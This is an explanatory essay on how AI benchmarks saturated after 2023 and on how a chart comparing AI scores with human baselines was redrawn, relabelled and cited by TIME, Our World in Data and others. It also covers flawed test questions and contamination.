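The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked which best predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, though it also has little data from before reasoning models.

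This is much better evidence of acceleration than the intervals in the table, but it concerns a different period. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, after Contextual AI drew its plots. Epoch AI also warned that the three measures give heavy weight to mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which lets laboratories train models intensively. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

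### After 2023

The lines still below zero in the post soon came close to it. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, 92.0% on HumanEval and 93.1% on BIG-Bench Hard. GSM8K and HumanEval have no firm crossing date because their human baseline was probably 100%, but these scores left little room for improvement. On BIG-Bench Hard, Claude was 1.3 points below the best human rater.

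Akhtar and colleagues still listed BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated in 2026. Their index depends on whether the leading models' scores differ from one another, and they can differ even when all of them are above the human average.

Harder versions of the old tests followed, such as MMLU-Pro in 2024 and BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2025. Developers also turned to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that took longer than most tests to saturate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* called GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many other tests made up of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours.

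Two of the hardest replacement benchmarks have also saturated or are well on the way. Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, when the best score was 8%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reported a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year and said that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, when models solved under 2%. Benjamin Todd, a writer who scores AI forecasts, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

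Both climbs took about 22 months, slightly longer than SuperGLUE's 20. So today's hardest benchmarks don't fall faster in calendar time than the language tests of 2019, although they are much harder.

Neither would fit easily on Contextual AI's chart. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't appear to have a measured human baseline, and no single person would be expected to know all its subjects. FrontierMath has a partial baseline from a 2025 competition held by Epoch AI, in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students attempted 23 problems in four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19%. If the chart used that average as its zero, a score of 94% would be at roughly plus 4.4.

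OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer, would be a better candidate. Humans score 72.35% on it. Stanford HAI reported that the best agents had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, which is about −0.10 on the chart's scale. They have probably passed the human score since.

Human baselines are also becoming unaffordable. The LessWrong forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a benchmark of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, and models might saturate the benchmark before its makers finished it.

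Epoch AI has already tried to get around this by setting problems that no human has solved, so the human score is 0% by definition. Its benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of mathematical questions whose answers a computer can check.

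## How TIME and Our World in Data reused the data

On 2 August 2023, within days of Contextual AI's post, TIME published Will Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. One of the charts showed Contextual AI's data on a new scale, with the first baseline at 0% and the human baseline at 100%. It left out MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and SuperGLUE. According to its title, the rate at which AI surpasses humans "is increasing".

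The new scale keeps the shape of every line, but its percentages are easy to misread. On HellaSwag, 0% means 47.3% of questions answered correctly, and 50% means about 71%. A reader who reads these percentages as exam marks will think that early systems got every question wrong.

The omissions matter more because they raise the share of benchmarks on which AI had matched human performance, from eight of twelve (two thirds) on Contextual AI's chart to seven of nine (78%) on TIME's. TIME left out BIG-Bench Hard, the one benchmark on which Contextual AI said models still lagged clearly. I doubt that TIME meant to make AI look better, since the three missing benchmarks are also the hardest to describe in two words.

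The title doesn't fit the nine lines well. AI matched people on five of the nine benchmarks from 2015 to 2018 and on only two from 2019 to 2023, according to the years Visual Capitalist later gave. Restoring SuperGLUE would raise the later count to three. Nine hand-picked tests can't establish how quickly AI is matching people, but these point to a peak around 2018.

Henshall argued that AI progress comes from computing power, data and better algorithms, and that all three would keep growing. This forecast didn't depend on the chart's title. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion operations, compared with about 700,000 for the first artificial neural network in 1957. He also reported a prediction that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, and explained why an expert at Epoch AI didn't expect this to stop them. Progress did continue, so the article's forecast proved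 more accurate than its chart title.

Visual Capitalist followed on 25 August with a graphic by Mark Belan. It used the same scale and the same nine benchmarks as TIME, so Belan probably worked from TIME's version. The accompanying table gave the year AI "matched human performance" for each skill, with "N/A" for grade-school mathematics and code generation. It listed 2017 for Switchboard without noting that researchers disagreed about whether any system had matched professional transcribers. Visual Capitalist also described the 0% mark as the best-known AI performance when the dataset was created, but Contextual AI had used the best score in the benchmark's own paper, which may be lower.

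### Our World in Data's version

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, added its version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, on 2 April 2024. The site brought back all twelve benchmarks and multiplied Contextual AI's numbers by 100, so lines start at −100 and reach the human baseline at zero.

| Version | Published | Benchmarks | First baseline | Human baseline | Lines named after |
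|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI | July 2023 | 12 | −1 | 0 | Benchmarks |
| TIME | August 2023 | 9 | 0% | 100% | Abilities |
| Visual Capitalist | August 2023 | 9 | 0% | 100% | Abilities |
| Our World in Data | April 2024 | 12 | −100 | 0 | Abilities |

The chart's subtitle, preserved in Wikimedia Commons' copy, says that a system above the zero line "scored more points than humans". That statement is true and doesn't extend to ability in general.

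The source entry has the title of the 2021 Dynabench paper but cites the 2023 blog post. The paper includes only six of the twelve benchmarks and nothing later than 2021.

The data cover 1998 to 2023 and have not changed since the chart appeared. Our World in Data set the update period at 365 days, so a new version has been overdue since April 2025. On 17 November 2026, the page listed the next update for 17 December, exactly 30 days later. Another copy of the page lists 3 January 2027. The date looks like an automatic placeholder that keeps moving forward. No update had appeared as of 5 December 2026.

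Scores that Anthropic reported in June 2024 would already raise the chart's mathematics line from about −18 to −8 and its code line from about −46 to −11, if the human baseline for both is a perfect score. A reader who opens the chart in late 2026 could easily mistake its last points for the current state of AI and conclude that AI is still worse than people at writing code, solving mathematics problems and complex reasoning.

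Some of the tests leave little room for scores above the human level, which the chart sets at zero. A perfect score on HellaSwag would reach only about +9, and if the human baseline for GSM8K is 100%, no system can rise above zero on it. The chart can't show AI far ahead of people on tests like these, so the several lines that end close to zero can suggest that AI rose to the human level and then stopped there.

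The later gains happened mostly on other tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that scores rose in a single year by 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of science questions, and by 67.3 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Neither test is on the chart. Our World in Data has a separate chart of FrontierMath results. Voronoi hosts both Visual Capitalist's graphic and *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, which uses Stanford's 2025 data instead of Contextual AI's.

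### What others used the chart to argue

The most official use of the data was in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), chaired by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and advised by an international panel of experts. The report used the six original lines from the 2021 paper, not Contextual AI's update, and extended the figure to 2024 with MMLU, BIG-Bench, GPQA and the mathematics benchmark MATH.

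They used the figure to argue that AI had advanced "increasingly rapidly" and had reached or passed average human performance on some benchmarks. They added almost immediately that benchmarks are "highly limited compared to real-world tasks" and that some models had accidentally been trained on the answers, but the figure itself doesn't include these caveats.

The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a similar figure, which also credits the 2021 data. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reprints that figure to support its argument that benchmarks are losing relevance, so a model's ability to generalise matters more. This use is closer to what Kiela and colleagues wanted the original to show.

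Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the much bolder prediction that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It appears in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Kannegieter (2024) dates to 4 June 2024. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner writes that widely used benchmarks once took decades to crack and that "now it feels like mere months". A graphic credited to Our World in Data, almost certainly a version of this chart, accompanies the claim.

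The chart's own benchmarks don't support "mere months", since even GLUE took models more than a year to beat. Aschenbrenner's main example, MMLU, took three years by his own account. He was right, though, to expect models to beat GPQA within a generation or two. Three months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA's hardest questions, matching one published score for experts, although Aschenbrenner had put experts at about 80%.

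### From benchmarks to abilities

Contextual AI labelled its lines with the names of benchmarks, which are unfamiliar to most people. The later versions named abilities instead. This made the chart easier to understand, but it also made the lines appear to measure those abilities rather than scores on particular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Visual Capitalist's label | Our World in Data's label |
|---|---|---|
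| MNIST | Handwriting recognition | Handwriting recognition |
| GLUE | Language understanding | Language understanding |
| HellaSwag | Common sense completion | Predictive reasoning |
| GSM8K | Grade school math | Math problem-solving |
| HumanEval | Code generation | Code generation |
| SuperGLUE | (left out) | Nuanced language interpretation |
| MMLU | (left out) | General knowledge tests |
| BIG-Bench Hard | (left out) | Complex reasoning |

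The same HellaSwag scores illustrate common sense in one chart and predictive reasoning in another. Both names overstate what the benchmark tests, which is picking the right ending to a short scene. "Math problem-solving" is a vaguer label than "grade school math" because it could include problems of any difficulty, up to research mathematics.

Our World in Data published its reasons for each label. It chose "complex reasoning" for BIG-Bench Hard because the tasks require logic and "creative thinking". Some of the 23 tasks need several steps of reasoning, but the label overstates the difficulty of at least one, which is to put words in alphabetical order. The label "general knowledge tests" understates the difficulty of MMLU, which includes questions from professional medicine and law.

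MNIST is the simplest example of the problem. It contains only handwritten digits, so a system can score above the human baseline for "handwriting recognition" without being able to read letters.

ZME Science's news article *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways* went further than the labels and presented the 2021 data as five human abilities that AI had overtaken, although it warned that AI can fail spectacularly outside tests. Melanie Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) responds to a similar headline in *Nature* about a chart from Stanford. Mitchell, a computer scientist, calls such a label a "wishful mnemonic", a name for what a test's makers hope it measures. She argues that beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark is different from beating them at reading comprehension.

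### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues had already argued against this in general in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Their title comes from a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that benchmarks presented as tests of general ability have the same flaw, and their examples were ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are all on the chart.

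The objection is partly about how a test's questions are chosen. A finite test can still be informative, as a driving test is, and a limited number of questions might be enough if they systematically sampled an ability or came from a theory of what the ability consists of. Raji and colleagues looked at how benchmark questions were chosen. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and discarded many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. ImageNet took its categories from an existing dictionary-like database. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

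A high score supports a claim about the benchmark's own tasks and data, and any broader claim needs separate evidence. Raji and colleagues didn't think that adding more tests would help, since a larger benchmark still wouldn't cover everything. They wanted researchers to use benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks.

The best reply is separate evidence that scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed about 80 language models on standard tests that included MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. A single underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well a model would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, which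 suggests that the tests measure something beyond their own questions.

I find this reply convincing for comparisons between models. A model that does much better on a dozen benchmarks is very probably more capable broadly, however arbitrary each benchmark is. But the chart compares models with people, so a score would have to predict the same things about both. As Mitchell says, test results may not relate to real-world performance in the way they do for humans. For example, a system trained on MNIST can't read letters, though a child who reads every digit correctly usually can.

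The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab encountered this mismatch in *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. At first, the pattern that ranks models sensibly ranked average humans above experts.

A more promising way to name abilities is to start from the questions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses a collection called ADeLe, in which each question has difficulty ratings on several scales. A model's ability on a scale then depends on the difficulty of the questions it can answer, regardless of what their benchmark is called. People can be placed on the same scales, so using them would give a chart like this one better labels.

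### What a high score can hide

The benchmarks are flawed even as measures of their own narrow tasks. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck thousands of MMLU questions. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error, such as a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

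Errors on this scale make the date when a system passed the human score nearly meaningless. Gemini Ultra passed the estimated expert score on MMLU by only 0.2 percentage points, while about 6% of the test's questions are faulty. The errors can also hide how good a system is. A system that knew every correct answer might score only about 94%, so the scores above 92% that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for undergraduate-level knowledge tests may be close to the real maximum.

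Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, reported in 2022 that 36% of the HellaSwag questions it sampled had errors, including garbled sentences and endings that made no sense. Most of these errors can't have hidden the expected answer, because the human baseline is so high. But it's unclear what a system learns from picking the least strange of four strange endings, and calling this "predictive reasoning" seems an overstatement.

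Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a different problem because it can raise a score without any gain in ability. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for contamination from GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from AI and matched them to the originals in difficulty, for example by the number of steps in each solution. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set.

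In the final version of the study, some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to fall further. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly fell, though. Contamination therefore affected some models, but it explains little of the rise in the chart's mathematics line, which follows the best systems.

New problems of the same kind can still miss some weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems reduced o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5%. A person who can solve the original problem would usually ignore the extra sentence. The result is from 2024, and newer models may well do better. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* describes robustness as something that comes with high performance on a task. If so, this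 weakness should fade as scores approach the maximum.
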